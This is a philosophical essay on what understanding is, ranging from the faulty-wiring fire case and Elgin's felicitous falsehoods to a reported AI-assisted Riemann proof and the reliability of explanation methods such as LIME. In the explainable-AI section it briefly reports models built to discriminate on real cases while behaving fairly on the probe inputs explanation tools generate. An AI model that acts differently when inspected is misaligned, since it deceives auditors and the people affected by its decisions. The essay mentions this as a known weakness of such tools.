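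Whether the boy understands therefore depends on what he did with the chief's answer. He does not understand if he can only repeat it, but he understands a little if he sees that the house would still be standing had the wiring been sound. The chief understands much more because he also knows what it was about the wiring that started the fire, but Grimm considers this a difference of degree. He gives the example of a person whose eyes water when she chops onions. She understands that the onions are responsible, and not the time of day or the colour of her shirt. A chemist knows that chopping releases certain sulphur compounds, so he can also predict that another vegetable with the same compounds would make her eyes water and that an onion without them would not. Grimm argues that if we said only the chemist understood, we would have to explain why chemistry is deep enough and fundamental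 physics isn't required. Much of what we ordinarily count as understanding would no longer qualify.

Grimm counts other kinds of dependence as well as causes, so his account can include mathematics, where nothing causes a theorem to be true. For example, St Francis was a good man because he was benevolent, but his goodness consisted in his benevolence and was not caused by it. A theorem can likewise depend on the facts that its proof uses without being caused by them.

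Pritchard replied that Grimm's proposal was ingenious but did not stand up to close scrutiny, though their views are closer than that suggests. Lawler reports that Pritchard agrees that understanding comes in degrees and thinks a rudimentary idea of how onions make eyes water is enough for a limited kind. If someone has no such idea and knows only that there would have been no tears without the onions, Grimm would say that she understands slightly, while Pritchard would say that she does not understand at all.

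Lawler gives a good reason to side with Pritchard about this person. Anyone who knows what "because" means can infer from "the house burned down because of faulty wiring" that sound wiring would probably have saved it, without knowing anything about wiring or fires. The inference can also fail. If Anne shoots Carl dead when Bob was about to shoot him anyway, Carl died because Anne shot him, but he would have died even if she hadn't. Lawler prefers to test whether someone can answer the question "What does that have to do with it?", a test she takes from the philosopher Bradford Skow. The chief can say what faulty wiring has to do with the fire, but the boy can't.

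Grimm could reply that the slightest degree of understanding is bound to be limited, and that his account covers much more than whether the fire would have happened. The chief can also say what difference a thicker cable or a working fuse would have made. Someone who can answer many such questions can usually say what the wiring had to do with the fire, so in practice mostly the same people will pass Grimm's test and Lawler's.

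Paulina Sliwa objects that Pritchard has misdescribed the boy. In a passage that Lawler quotes, she imagines a child who has no idea what faulty wiring is and for whom the chief's explanation does not rule out lightning or arson. This child neither understands nor knows why the house burned. He knows only that something grown-ups call "faulty wiring" was responsible. Sliwa thinks that a child who knows enough to believe the explanation already understands to some degree. Lawler replies that a boy could fall between these two cases. He may know roughly what wiring is, and even guess how it could start a fire, without knowing how it started this one. Lawler calls this *shallow* knowledge why. To understand, the boy would also need to know what connected the wiring with the fire.

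### Understanding as a set of abilities

Baumberger replaces "grasping" with abilities taken from a proposal by Alison Hills. On her account, a person who understands why p can also follow someone else's explanation of it, and can reason from p to q as well as from q to p. Grimm discusses an example in which someone accepts from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms, but has nothing to say about fish or about animals kept in better conditions. A similar test for the homeowner would be to ask him whether his neighbour's house is safe if the same electrician wired it in the same year.

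Hills concludes that understanding why is not a form of knowledge, because a person can know the reason and lack the abilities that understanding requires. Grimm agrees that this can happen but thinks that the abilities come with a richer kind of knowledge. Whether we call understanding "knowledge" may not matter much, since someone checking whether a patient understood an AI's diagnosis would ask much the same questions on either view.

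Defining understanding in terms of abilities also leaves open how good those abilities must be. Someone may be able to explain a house fire in her own words and still be badly wrong about a fire in a chemical plant. This fits Grimm's claim that understanding comes in degrees. Anyone assessing a person who relies on an AI's explanation therefore has to ask whether her abilities are good enough for the cases she will meet, not just whether she has them.

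### Does understanding survive luck?

Kvanvig thinks understanding is compatible with even more luck than Pritchard allows. He imagines a reader who learns from a history book why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. The book is accurate, but most other books on the subject are full of errors, and she could just as easily have picked up one of those. She can use what she read to answer a wide range of questions about the Comanche's success. Kvanvig concludes that she understands why the Comanche dominated the region but does not know why, because she could so easily have been wrong.

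In his 2006 paper, Grimm answers by separating bad sources from bad environments. If the book's author invented everything and happened to be right, the reader neither knows nor understands why the Comanche dominated the plains. If the author was an expert and only the other books were bad, the reader may well have both knowledge and understanding. Grimm supports this with an example from John Hawthorne. Six children each look up the capital of Austria in a different book, and only one of the books is right. When Hawthorne asked people which child knew the capital, they chose the one whose book said Vienna.

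The verdict changes if the reader has believed twenty books of falsehoods about dinosaurs, space exploration and so on before she reads the accurate one. We would then be less willing to say that she knows why the Comanche dominated the plains, and also less willing to say that she understands why. Grimm needs only that the two judgements change together.

Grimm was later less sure that luck rules out either understanding or knowledge. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, he suggests that when we ask whether someone has an ability, we care more about whether she has it than about how she got it. Both understanding and the kind of knowledge it consists in may then be compatible with luck. He can still claim that understanding is knowledge, but he has to give up the common assumption that knowledge is never lucky.

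These philosophers rely heavily on what it seems natural to say about such cases. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, in *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, tested what other people say, using an example of Grimm's. Becky sees a blacksmith hit a chestnut with a hammer and correctly concludes that the blow made it explode. In one version, the blacksmith's chestnuts nearly always explode from the heat of the anvil just before the hammer lands, but Becky happens to see the one time the hammer causes the explosion. In another, she has accidentally eaten a hallucinogenic plant, and her hallucination happens to match reality. The study also included two comparison versions, one with an ordinary true belief and one with a false belief.

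The researchers asked 154 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed either that Becky knew why the chestnut exploded or that she understood why. Luck in the environment made no significant difference to either rating. The hallucination lowered both to around the middle of the scale. Ratings of knowing and understanding did not differ significantly in any version, or in a second experiment in which each person rated both.

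This is evidence against Kvanvig and Pritchard, who both expected some kinds of luck to destroy knowledge but leave understanding intact. It also counts against Grimm's original verdict that Becky neither knew nor understood, which he invented the example to support. Ordinary usage cannot settle what knowledge is, but here it weakens an argument that starts from what seems natural to say. Pritchard's claim that environmental luck destroys knowledge also faces contrary evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, over 80% of participants in one study of fake-barn cases said that the person did know, and in another study most professional philosophers agreed. If the driver knows that he is looking at a barn, the lucky homeowner presumably knows why his house burned down, and the homeowner's case no longer separates understanding from knowledge.

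Khalifa (2013), in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, doubts that the homeowner even understands. The homeowner would apparently have believed anyone in a fire officer's uniform, so there is no sign that he can tell a right explanation from a wrong one. Khalifa holds that a person who grasps an explanation must be able to evaluate it, by working out what evidence to expect if each rival explanation were true and rejecting those that do not fit the evidence.

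Khalifa compares two people, Tommy and Mira. Tommy can tell real firefighters from fake ones, but cannot tell a correct explanation of the fire from an incorrect one. Mira cannot tell the firefighters apart, but she recognises the correct explanation whoever offers it. Mira's understanding seems secure, while Tommy's is at least doubtful. Mira also does not depend on luck, because she would have rejected the fake firefighters' false explanations and so was in little danger of being wrong about the fire.

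The same reasoning applies to a doctor who can choose among ten diagnostic programs, only one of which is any good, and happens to choose that one. The program attributes her patient's tiredness to an underactive thyroid. If she can check this explanation against blood tests and the patient's other symptoms, she would probably have caught the other programs' mistakes, so she both knows and understands why the patient is tired. If she cannot check it, she was lucky to be right, but it is doubtful that she understands why the patient is tired. Khalifa allows that some understanding may be lucky, but thinks it will always be inferior to understanding that comes with the corresponding knowledge. This seems the best answer to Pritchard's luck argument, because the abilities that make someone understand an explanation also tend to protect her from believing a false one.

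### Does understanding have to be an achievement?

People often come to understand things with hardly any effort. Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, contrast working out why M-theory, a theory in physics, needs eleven dimensions with working out that a tumble dryer has stopped because it is unplugged. They also describe a novice fire officer, not especially bright, whose course covered faulty wiring in the first few days, so he sees at once that it caused a fire. He understands why the house burned, though far less richly than a scientist who has studied the fire's chemistry. Whiting (2012), in *Epistemic Value and Achievement*, gives the example of noticing slugs on his lettuces and so understanding why the lettuces are failing.

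Lawler thinks that the dryer and fire officer examples are weaker objections to Pritchard than they seem. Someone who finds that the dryer is unplugged has to apply what she knows about cables and electricity, and a significant level of ability need not be rare. But Lawler offers her own counterexample, in which someone learns from a reliable person that chopping onions releases an irritant gas, which stimulates tears. The learner can now explain how chopping onions causes tears, although all she had to do was understand a sentence. This one easy case is enough to show that understanding why is not always a strong achievement, though it leaves open how far people can pass on explanations of harder things in this way.

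Whiting objects more generally that achievement could explain at most why it is valuable to *come* to understand something, not why it is valuable to understand it. A mathematician who works out a theorem over ten years has achieved more than a student who learns it from a good textbook in an afternoon, but the student may understand it just as well. Carter and Gordon think that when understanding why has special value, that value comes from understanding the wider subject. That would explain why the scientist's understanding of the fire seems worth more than the novice's, even though both are right about the cause.

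A person who relies on an AI's work may deserve little credit for discovering a result and still come to understand why it is true. This would be in doubt if understanding had to be an achievement, since the AI did the difficult part, but Whiting's objection removes that doubt.

### What three readers learn from one line about the Riemann proof

When Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he gave other mathematicians one line about how it works. He wrote that Claude had suggested a chain of √X theta lifts for a von Mangoldt sum of length X, each of which would imitate multiplicity. He expected this to astonish mathematicians, but most other people will need the terms defined first.

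The *von Mangoldt sum* of length X is a way of counting primes. For each whole number up to X that is a power of a prime p, it adds log p. The total is close to X, and the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if the difference is never much larger than √X.

Mathematicians long ago proved a related hypothesis about the number of solutions to an equation in a finite number system. The simplest kind of system has q numbers, where q is prime, and its arithmetic wraps round like the hours on a clock. For many equations in two unknowns, the number of solutions is close to q, with an error of about √q. Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove such results. He constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every point he wanted to count. If its degree is 1,000, it has at most 1,000 zeros, so there are at most 1,000 such points.

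*Multiplicity* makes this limit tighter. The polynomial (x − 1)³ is zero at x = 1 three times over, which uses up all three zeros its degree allows. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 is zero ten times over at every point Stepanov wants to count, there can be at most 100 points. But a higher multiplicity m also requires a polynomial of higher degree. Ignoring constants, the error in Stepanov's count is about m + q/m. If q is about 10,000, a multiplicity of 10 gives an error of about 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, and a multiplicity of 1,000 gives the same. The best choice is the square root of q, about 100, which gives an error of about 100 + 100 = 200.

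Mathematicians usually detect multiple zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge's proof uses theta lifts for this purpose. A *theta lift* turns a highly symmetrical function into one with different symmetries, and a chain of theta lifts applies one after another.

A layperson who read Alpöge's line without these definitions would be like Sliwa's child. She would know only that something mathematicians call "theta lifts" made the proof work. With the definitions, she can understand why Stepanov needed a multiplicity of about √q, because she can try other values and see the error grow. She still has at most shallow knowledge of the new proof, because she knows that theta lifts serve the same purpose in it as multiplicity did in Stepanov's, but not how they do so.

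Grimm might say that she understands the new proof slightly, since she can see that it would fail without something in that role. Pritchard would say that she does not, because she cannot explain what a theta lift has to do with multiplicity. Pritchard's verdict seems better here, and one of Grimm's own examples from 2006 supports it. A teacher tells a student that the key to a proof is that one element is divisible by another. The student believes this but does not see how the theorem depends on it. The teacher can keep explaining, and the student can accept each further step on trust without ever grasping the proof.

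A number theorist who knows Stepanov's argument learns much more from the same line. She can see why the chain should have about √X lifts, since √X corresponds to Stepanov's √q. She can also say that with a much shorter chain, the error would probably be too large to prove the hypothesis. Grimm and Hills would count this as understanding, though only of the proof's strategy. She cannot say why theta lifts behave like multiplicity unless she also knows a good deal about them.

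She is also relying on an analogy. Lean checked the proof but not Alpöge's description of it. If the length of the chain matters for a different reason than in Stepanov's argument, her explanation is plausible but wrong.

Alpöge had been looking for something like this line before Claude produced it. He already had an argument like Stepanov's, but its multiplicity was only one, and he was trying to get a higher one. When Claude suggested √X lifts, he could see what they were for, and he wrote that it was hard to imagine any other length. But he also wrote that he had little mastery of the kind of symmetrical functions involved and was presenting the proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

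On Pritchard's account, Alpöge's grasp of the strategy is an achievement because it depends on his long preparation for the problem. His knowledge that the lifts do what the strategy requires is mostly not his own achievement, because it depends on Claude's work and on Lean. Grimm would say that Alpöge understands the proof in the same way as the number theorist, but somewhat better. On both accounts he could understand it better still, and he has said he intends to keep studying the argument until he can explain it properly to others.

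## Can an explanation that is not strictly true give understanding?

When the number theorist compares Alpöge's proof with Stepanov's, she treats a chain of √X theta lifts as a multiplicity of √X. This is literally false, because the lifts only imitate multiplicity. If understanding is factive, her explanation would seem to give her no understanding. Yet scientists often explain things this way. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *True Enough* gives the example of astronomers, who may treat the planets as points with no size when calculating their motion. Hardly anyone would conclude that astronomers do not understand why the planets move as they do.

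### Elgin's case against strict truth

Catherine Elgin has argued for more than twenty years that idealisations are part of what scientists understand. Idealisations are deliberate misrepresentations, such as a surface without friction or a population of infinite size. Elgin (2004), in *True Enough*, called the useful ones *felicitous falsehoods*. She held that they are true enough for their purpose, and that theories containing them can still be tested against the facts. Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and The Facts*, argued from this that understanding is not factive. In her view, requiring strict truth fits neither how people ordinarily talk about understanding nor how scientists work. Her book *True Enough* (2017) develops a general theory of knowledge on this basis. She points out there that scientists do not regard idealisations as temporary, because they expect better models to replace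 the present ones but do not expect to manage without models.

Simplicity alone does not make a falsehood felicitous. The homeowner who blames an arsonist for a fire that faulty wiring caused has a simple story, but it is wrong about the very thing he wants to understand. Elgin explains what a good idealisation gets right in terms of *exemplification*, the relation between a sample and what it is a sample of. A paint card has a colour, a size and a shape, but it is a sample only of the colour. As *Understanding* explains, the card can show a customer what the paint is like even if its shade is very slightly off. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin, 2022) gives the example of diagrams that show the Earth's orbit as a long ellipse. The real orbit is so nearly circular that its longest and shortest diameters differ by about one part in 7,000. The diagrams exemplify being elliptical, which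 the orbit is, but not the orbit's exact shape.

Because a model exemplifies only some features, it can be good for one purpose and useless for another. An economist may be able to explain trends in car sales by treating every buyer as perfectly rational, if the buyers' quirks cancel out. A psychologist who wants to know why teenage boys like flashy cars would learn nothing from that model, because it ignores the quirks she is studying.

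Elgin argues in *Models in Scientific Understanding* that understanding a topic takes more than one good model. She defines such understanding as endorsing, on reflection, a connected network of commitments that is grounded in fact, responds to the evidence and allows the person to draw worthwhile inferences. The parts of the network must also be in *reflective equilibrium*, which roughly means that they support each other and that the whole is at least as reasonable as any available alternative. So the evidence bears on the network as a whole, and an idealisation that keeps leading to wrong results must be dropped.

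Elgin (2020) does not want anyone to believe falsehoods. In *Replies*, she follows the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen in distinguishing belief from *acceptance*. Accepting a statement means being willing and able to use it in reasoning or action when trying to find something out. A biologist may accept that a population is infinite in order to set aside the effects of chance on its genes. She knows it is finite, so she will not infer that it can never die out.

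A person can also know a theory thoroughly without accepting it. Emma Gordon gives the example of Stella, a creationist who teaches the theory of evolution competently. Elgin thinks that Stella understands the theory much as a critic understands *Paradise Lost*, but that she does not understand how the diversity of life came about.

Elgin also makes the bolder claim that an idealised model can give *better* understanding than an accurate one. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together. Because they leave out how each species breeds, they apply to cheetahs and gazelles as well as to starfish and molluscs, and Elgin extends them to predatory lenders and needy borrowers. A detailed account of each pair would be more accurate, but it would hide the pattern the pairs share. This example shows that leaving things out can help, but not quite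 that falsehood can, since an account that does not mention breeding may be incomplete without being false. The gas laws are a better test because they misrepresent gases.

### One mole of carbon dioxide

The ideal gas law is pV = nRT, where p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T the temperature in kelvin and R a constant. Physicists can derive it by assuming that molecules take up no space and exert no forces on each other at a distance. There are no such molecules. Johannes van der Waals corrected both assumptions in the 1870s. For one mole of gas, his equation is

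p = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

The constant b allows for the space the molecules take up, and a for their attraction to each other. One mole of carbon dioxide is 44 grams. With the usual constants (a = 3.64 and b = 0.0427, in litres, bars and moles), the two equations give these pressures at 300 K, or about 27 °C:

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Ideal result too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
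| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar | 0.4% |
| 1 litre | 24.9 bar | 22.4 bar | 11% |
| 0.1 litre | 249 bar | 71 bar | about 250% |

At 25 litres, the gas is close to ordinary atmospheric pressure, and many gauges would not show the difference between the two results. The ideal law also helps explain what happens when the gas is compressed. In half the space, the molecules hit each part of the container's wall twice as often, so the pressure doubles. Van der Waals's equation gives an increase by a factor of 1.99.

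Halving the volume from 1 litre multiplies the pressure by only 1.78. The explanation that molecules hit the wall is still partly right, but it leaves out two effects that now matter. At 1 litre, the molecules' attraction to each other lowers the pressure by 3.6 bar, while their size raises it by 1.1 bar. At 0.1 litre, some of the carbon dioxide has turned to liquid. Nobody could understand this from the ideal law, because it assumes that molecules do not attract each other, and such molecules would never condense.

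So the ideal law seems true enough at 25 litres and clearly not at 0.1. Whether it is true enough at 1 litre depends on what the person wants to know. An engineer checking that a tank rated for 100 bar will hold the gas can ignore an error of 11%, especially as it makes her more cautious. But a supplier who used the law and the pressure to calculate how much gas a customer had received would undercharge by about a tenth.

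If accuracy were all that mattered, scientists would always use the *virial equation*, pV/nRT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …, written here for one mole. Adding terms can make it as accurate as anyone likes. Rewriting van der Waals's equation in this form gives a B of about −0.10 litres, so the first correction is about −0.4% at 25 litres and −10% at 1 litre. Elgin thinks it is misleading to mention the further terms when they make no difference. She cites the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should not give more information than their purpose requires. Listeners assume that what they hear is relevant, so they would wonder what the extra terms were for.

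### How much has to be true?

Philosophers who think understanding is factive have several ways of dealing with such cases. Jonathan Kvanvig allows a person who understands a subject to have some false beliefs about it, as long as they are peripheral. Gordon applies this idea to Copernicus, who wrongly thought the sun had an absolute position in space. She argues that this mistake was not central to his view, so he could still understand the motion of the Earth. In *Replies*, Elgin answers that Copernicus also believed the Earth's orbit was a circle, which is harder to dismiss as peripheral. The false assumptions behind the ideal gas law are even more central, since physicists use them to derive it.

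Elgin's answer to Kvanvig works, but the example of Copernicus also shows how much closeness to the truth matters. The circular orbit he proposed was only slightly wrong, and he would have understood the Earth's motion much less well if he had thought the orbit was square. The ideal gas law is likewise useful at 25 litres because the real forces between molecules have almost no effect there. The philosopher of science Michael Strevens holds that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result, and so draws attention to what does. Setting the forces to zero conveys the truth that they hardly matter in this case.

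Kareem Khalifa goes further and denies that the false part of an idealisation adds anything to understanding. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, recounts an argument she and Khalifa made about the virial equation, whose successive terms come from increasingly accurate descriptions of the molecules. A physicist who sees these terms shrink almost to nothing learns that the forces between molecules are negligible without having to pretend that they do not exist. On this view, the falsehood in the ideal gas law only makes the law easier to use than the accurate equation. Le Bihan, in *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods*, similarly treats falsehoods as having only instrumental value. Ross (2023), in *The truth about better understanding?*, argues that even a strictly factive theory of understanding can meet Elgin's objections.

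Insa Lawler and Collin Rice think that people understand by extracting truths from a false model and discarding the rest. This is easy with the carbon dioxide. At 300 K and 25 litres, halving the volume nearly doubles the pressure, because the molecules hit each part of the wall nearly twice as often, and the forces between them change the pressure by less than 1%. All of that is literally true, and the ideal law seems to add nothing to the understanding of someone who grasps it.

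Elgin replies that extraction may often be impossible, because a model may be the only way of finding out about the phenomenon. If scientists threw the model away, they would have no reason to believe the truths they had taken from it. She writes, "We understand in terms of our models, not despite them." She also borrows Paul Teller's example of the speed of sound in air. It depends on temperature and pressure, which vary slightly from place to place, so no real sample of air has one exact speed of sound, and any statement that gives one is an idealisation.

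Neither reply seems decisive. Scientists may need a false model as evidence for a truth, but the falsehood need not be part of what they understand. A detective may need a suspect's lies to work out what happened, but the lies are not part of what she then understands. Teller's example shows that exact values are often false, but a scientist can avoid them by giving a range. For example, it can be strictly true that the speed of sound everywhere in a room is between 343 and 345 metres per second.

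Elgin has a better case about what people actually reason with. Tamer Nawar suggests replacing pV = nRT with "approximately, pV = nRT", which is true in the right conditions. Elgin answers that the replacement will not always work as a premise. If a calculation has ten steps and each may be wrong by 1%, the result may be wrong by more than 10%, so a careful person who used only true premises would have to track the possible error throughout. Physicists usually reason with the simple law and check afterwards that it was safe to use. They accept the law, in Elgin's sense, and much of their skill with gases is knowing when they can do so.

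The two sides are closer than the word "non-factive" suggests. Carter and Gordon object that if understanding needed no truth at all, it would be hard to explain why people appeal to facts when they disagree about who understands something. This is a good objection to a wholly non-factive view, but Elgin requires the network to be grounded in fact and the model to exemplify features that the phenomenon really has. Factivists accept that people can use false models to reach the truth. The two sides still disagree about whether the falsehood is part of the understanding or only a tool for getting it. On either view, a person who wants to understand why something happened needs an explanation that is right about the dependence she is asking about.

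The number theorist's analogy is therefore true enough to explain the chain's length if shortening the chain weakens the bound on the primes in roughly the way that lowering the multiplicity weakens Stepanov's bound.

### Simplified explanations of AI models

Computer scientists often explain the output of an opaque AI model by building a simpler model that imitates it. One influential method is LIME, published in 2016 and described in Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). LIME starts with a single case, such as a rejected loan application, and makes many slightly altered copies, with a different income or debt, for example. It runs the copies through the original model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies most like the original case most heavily. The weights in the sum show which features mattered most to the decision.

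Suppose a lender's model scores each applicant as income − debt²/20, with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and the lender approves any score of 30 or more. An applicant with an income of £40,000 and a debt of £20,000 scores 40 − 400/20 = 20, so the lender rejects her. For small changes around her case, a method like LIME would show that each £1,000 of extra income adds one point and each £1,000 of debt she repays adds about two. This would correctly show her that reducing her debt a little would help her more than increasing her income by the same amount.

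The explanation is an idealisation, since the lender's model does not use a weighted sum. If the applicant uses it to work out how much to repay, she will conclude that repaying £5,000 would gain her the ten points she needs. But with a debt of £15,000 she would score only 28.75, and the model would reject her again. She has to repay about £5,900. The explanation would also mislead someone who applied it to other people. For an applicant who owes only £5,000, repaying £1,000 adds about half a point, so income matters more than debt.

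The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should not rely on a simple model's explanations of a black box model when the stakes are high. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanations must be wrong", because if the simple model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If the two agree in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so a user cannot trust any particular one. Other critics say these methods give people "ersatz understanding", because a simple model that works differently from the original can only rationalise the original's decisions.

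Will Fleisher replies that the same argument would count against much of science. The ideal gas law also works differently from a real gas and sometimes gives the wrong pressure. In his view, LIME has the benefits of a good idealisation. It is simple enough for people to follow, and it picks out the pattern that interests the user from the many others in the model. It also marks features as unimportant by setting their influence to zero, as the gas law does with the forces between molecules. He concludes that nothing in principle prevents people from gaining real understanding from it.

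Fleisher is right in principle, but physicists can rely on the ideal gas law because they know roughly where it fails, and in practice that knowledge is missing for AI explanations. If the law failed in a random tenth of cases, Rudin's argument would apply to it too. LIME helps by warning users when it cannot find a simple model that fits well. But Sullivan cites tests in which the best of several explanation methods agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Other researchers built models for which both LIME and SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among its features, gave explanations that hid the most important feature. One way to do this is to build a model that discriminates when it handles real applications but not when it detects the artificial copies that such methods create.

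Rudin's other argument is more troubling, because it applies even when the two models agree. Programs that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again typically use age and criminal record but not race. In the American data, both are correlated with race, so a simple model based on race might imitate the program's predictions fairly well. Its explanations, such as "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", would misstate what the program does. Rudin thinks ProPublica's journalists made this kind of mistake when they analysed COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. She suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

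Elgin's account gives the same verdict on the race explanation. It does not exemplify anything about how the program works, because the program does not depend on race in the way the explanation suggests. It resembles the arson story more than the ideal gas law. (A summary could still be worth having, since a person who wants to know whether the program's predictions fall more heavily on black prisoners is not asking how it calculates them.)

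Sullivan proposes a test to distinguish the two kinds of case: remove from the original model's input the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, and check whether the decision stays the same. The race explanation would fail, because removing someone's age and record would often change the program's prediction. Comparing the two models' outputs cannot detect this failure. When Sullivan wrote, she knew of no experimental test of this kind, and she thought that a good explanation might need both to pass one and to match the model's outputs.

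### True enough for whom?

An explanation that passed such a test might still not be good enough for everyone. Sullivan begins her evaluation by asking what the explanation is for. She describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This overstated how much farms were to blame, and the modellers later removed the simplification. It might have been harmless in a model used only to estimate the total, but people were using this one to decide who was responsible.

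The invented loan explanation is likewise true enough for an engineer who wants to check that the model takes debt into account. An applicant who wants to know how much to repay would also need a warning about the size of the error. The explanation would not be enough for a regulator who wants to know how the lender treats borrowers in general, because it describes only the model's behaviour near one case.

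The user's background matters too. A physicist who sees the forces between molecules set to zero knows they are not really zero and reads the zero as "negligible here". A loan applicant who sees a zero next to her postcode may not know whether the model ignores postcodes, gives them little weight or would give them much more weight if she moved to another city. In Elgin's terms, the physicist accepts the idealisation without believing it, while the applicant may believe it. Sullivan notes that the ideal gas law works well partly because its audience knows where it departs from the truth.

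Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, holds that the purpose of explaining a model or a decision is to make it understandable to the people with a stake in it. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, define understanding by what a person can do. On that approach, one could test the loan applicant's understanding by asking her what would happen if she repaid £5,000. If she confidently gives the wrong answer, the explanation was not true enough for her, even if an engineer could have used it safely.

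Different methods can also give different explanations of the same decision. *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (Fleisher 2023) takes up this problem. Elgin's account allows for some disagreement. Physicists model the atomic nucleus both as a drop of liquid and as a rigid shell, and each model is useful for different problems, although nobody could believe both. Two explanations of a loan decision can differ harmlessly in the same way if one shows which small change would reverse the decision and the other shows what the model relies on most across all applicants. If both are meant to show which small change would reverse the decision but give different answers, the applicant can try both changes on the original model and see which works.

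Someone with a perfect explanation of a model may still not understand what the model makes predictions about. Fleisher describes a program that distinguished wolves from huskies very reliably in its training photographs. LIME showed that it was relying on the snow in the background. A person who learned this understood why the program had classified an animal as a wolf and had good reason not to trust it on other photographs, but learned nothing about what makes an animal a wolf.

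Rudin recommends models simple enough to need no second model to explain them. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When a simple model is as accurate as a complex one, there is little reason to accept an explanation that may be wrong. Fleisher agrees, but points out that simple models are much less accurate at some tasks, such as recognising images. For those tasks, people have to choose between an idealised explanation and none, and an idealised one is worth having if they can find out where it fails.

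## Can an AI pass on understanding as well as answers?

An explanation can be accurate enough for its purpose and still not help the person who receives it understand. If an AI stated exactly why the Riemann hypothesis is true, a mathematician who read the explanation might understand it no better than a boy understands why his house burned down when he hears that the cause was faulty wiring. Some philosophers think hearing an explanation is never enough by itself to make anyone understand.

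### The case against understanding by testimony

A person learns something by *testimony* when she learns it because someone tells her. Nearly everyone agrees that people gain knowledge this way. In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett says the traditional view is that they cannot gain understanding this way, and finds that view in Plato. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates says that jurors who reach the right verdict from what others tell them have a true belief but lack the *episteme* of an eyewitness. Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, drew on this passage in 1980 to argue that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer the way knowledge does.

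Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, quotes two recent versions of this view. Linda Zagzebski holds that a good teacher can at best recreate the conditions in which a student may come to understand, because the student has to do the thinking herself. Alison Hills holds that testimony can justify a belief but is not usually a good way to gain understanding, which she thinks requires abilities. Malfatti (2019), in *On Understanding and Testimony*, illustrates the point with swimming. Someone sitting by a pool can follow every word of a backstroke lesson and trust the instructor completely, but she cannot swim until she gets in and practises.

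### What the hearer already knows

Boyd replies that this is true only when what is being explained is hard for the listener to understand. In his main example, a baseball pitcher deliberately throws four bad pitches, which lets the batter walk to first base. A spectator knows the game well but has never seen this tactic. A friend tells him that this batter is very good and the next one is poor, so it is safer to pitch to the next one. The spectator understands at once because he already grasped how the parts of the game fit together and lacked only one piece of information.

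Zagzebski could reply that the spectator still had to do the mental work, but a hearer has to do some even to gain knowledge. As Hazlett points out, nobody can believe something on another person's behalf, and a hearer who lacks the concepts in a sentence cannot learn from it. A speaker cannot supply those concepts by uttering the sentence, yet testimony can still give knowledge to hearers who have them. Likewise, testimony should be able to give understanding to hearers who already have the abilities that understanding requires. Grimm has defended a similar view, and *Education and the Transmission of Understanding* argues that teaching can in principle transmit understanding, though good teachers also want their students to be able to produce knowledge for themselves.

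This seems right about the spectator, but it helps less with the Riemann hypothesis. Boyd mentions the hypothesis as something a mathematics professor finds easy to understand, and she may well find it easy to understand what it says. Its proof is another matter, since nobody yet has the background that would make it easy. (Hazlett sets mathematical understanding aside altogether, on the grounds that it raises further questions.)

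Malfatti explains in more detail what the right background does. She thinks people understand something when it fits with what they already accept, and she describes three ways it may fail to fit. It may surprise them because it doesn't follow from anything else they accept, puzzle them because it contradicts something they accept, or be isolated, so that they can't use it in their reasoning. Many of the intermediate results in the Riemann proof are probably isolated for every living mathematician, who could accept any of them on Lean's authority and have no idea what to do with it. Malfatti's account also explains why some speakers are better than others at getting people to understand. A good teacher finds out what the student already accepts and supplies the missing connection.

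A reader can come to understand a subject from an AI's explanation if the explanation is correct and suits her background, even if the AI does not understand the subject itself. Similarly, an actor who reads a good physics lecture aloud may understand none of it, and some of the audience may still come to understand the physics. Boyd assumes, for the sake of argument, that speakers can pass on only understanding that they have. But Malfatti argues in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (2019) that speakers who do not understand a subject can even intentionally help others understand it, by using a theory or some other representation of it. Some philosophers would also deny that an AI's output is testimony, because no person vouches for it, but this makes little difference to whether the reader can understand the subject from it.

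### When a model gives only a prediction

Many AI systems don't explain their outputs. A forecasting network may predict a storm's track, for example, without its users knowing how it reached that prediction. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that this opacity is not the main thing that stops scientists from using such models to understand the world.

She starts with a much simpler model, which the economist Thomas Schelling designed to study why neighbourhoods become segregated. He placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and this repeats until no coin moves. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays put even if only three are of its own kind. The board still ends up segregated, although no coin has to be in the majority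 to stay where it is.

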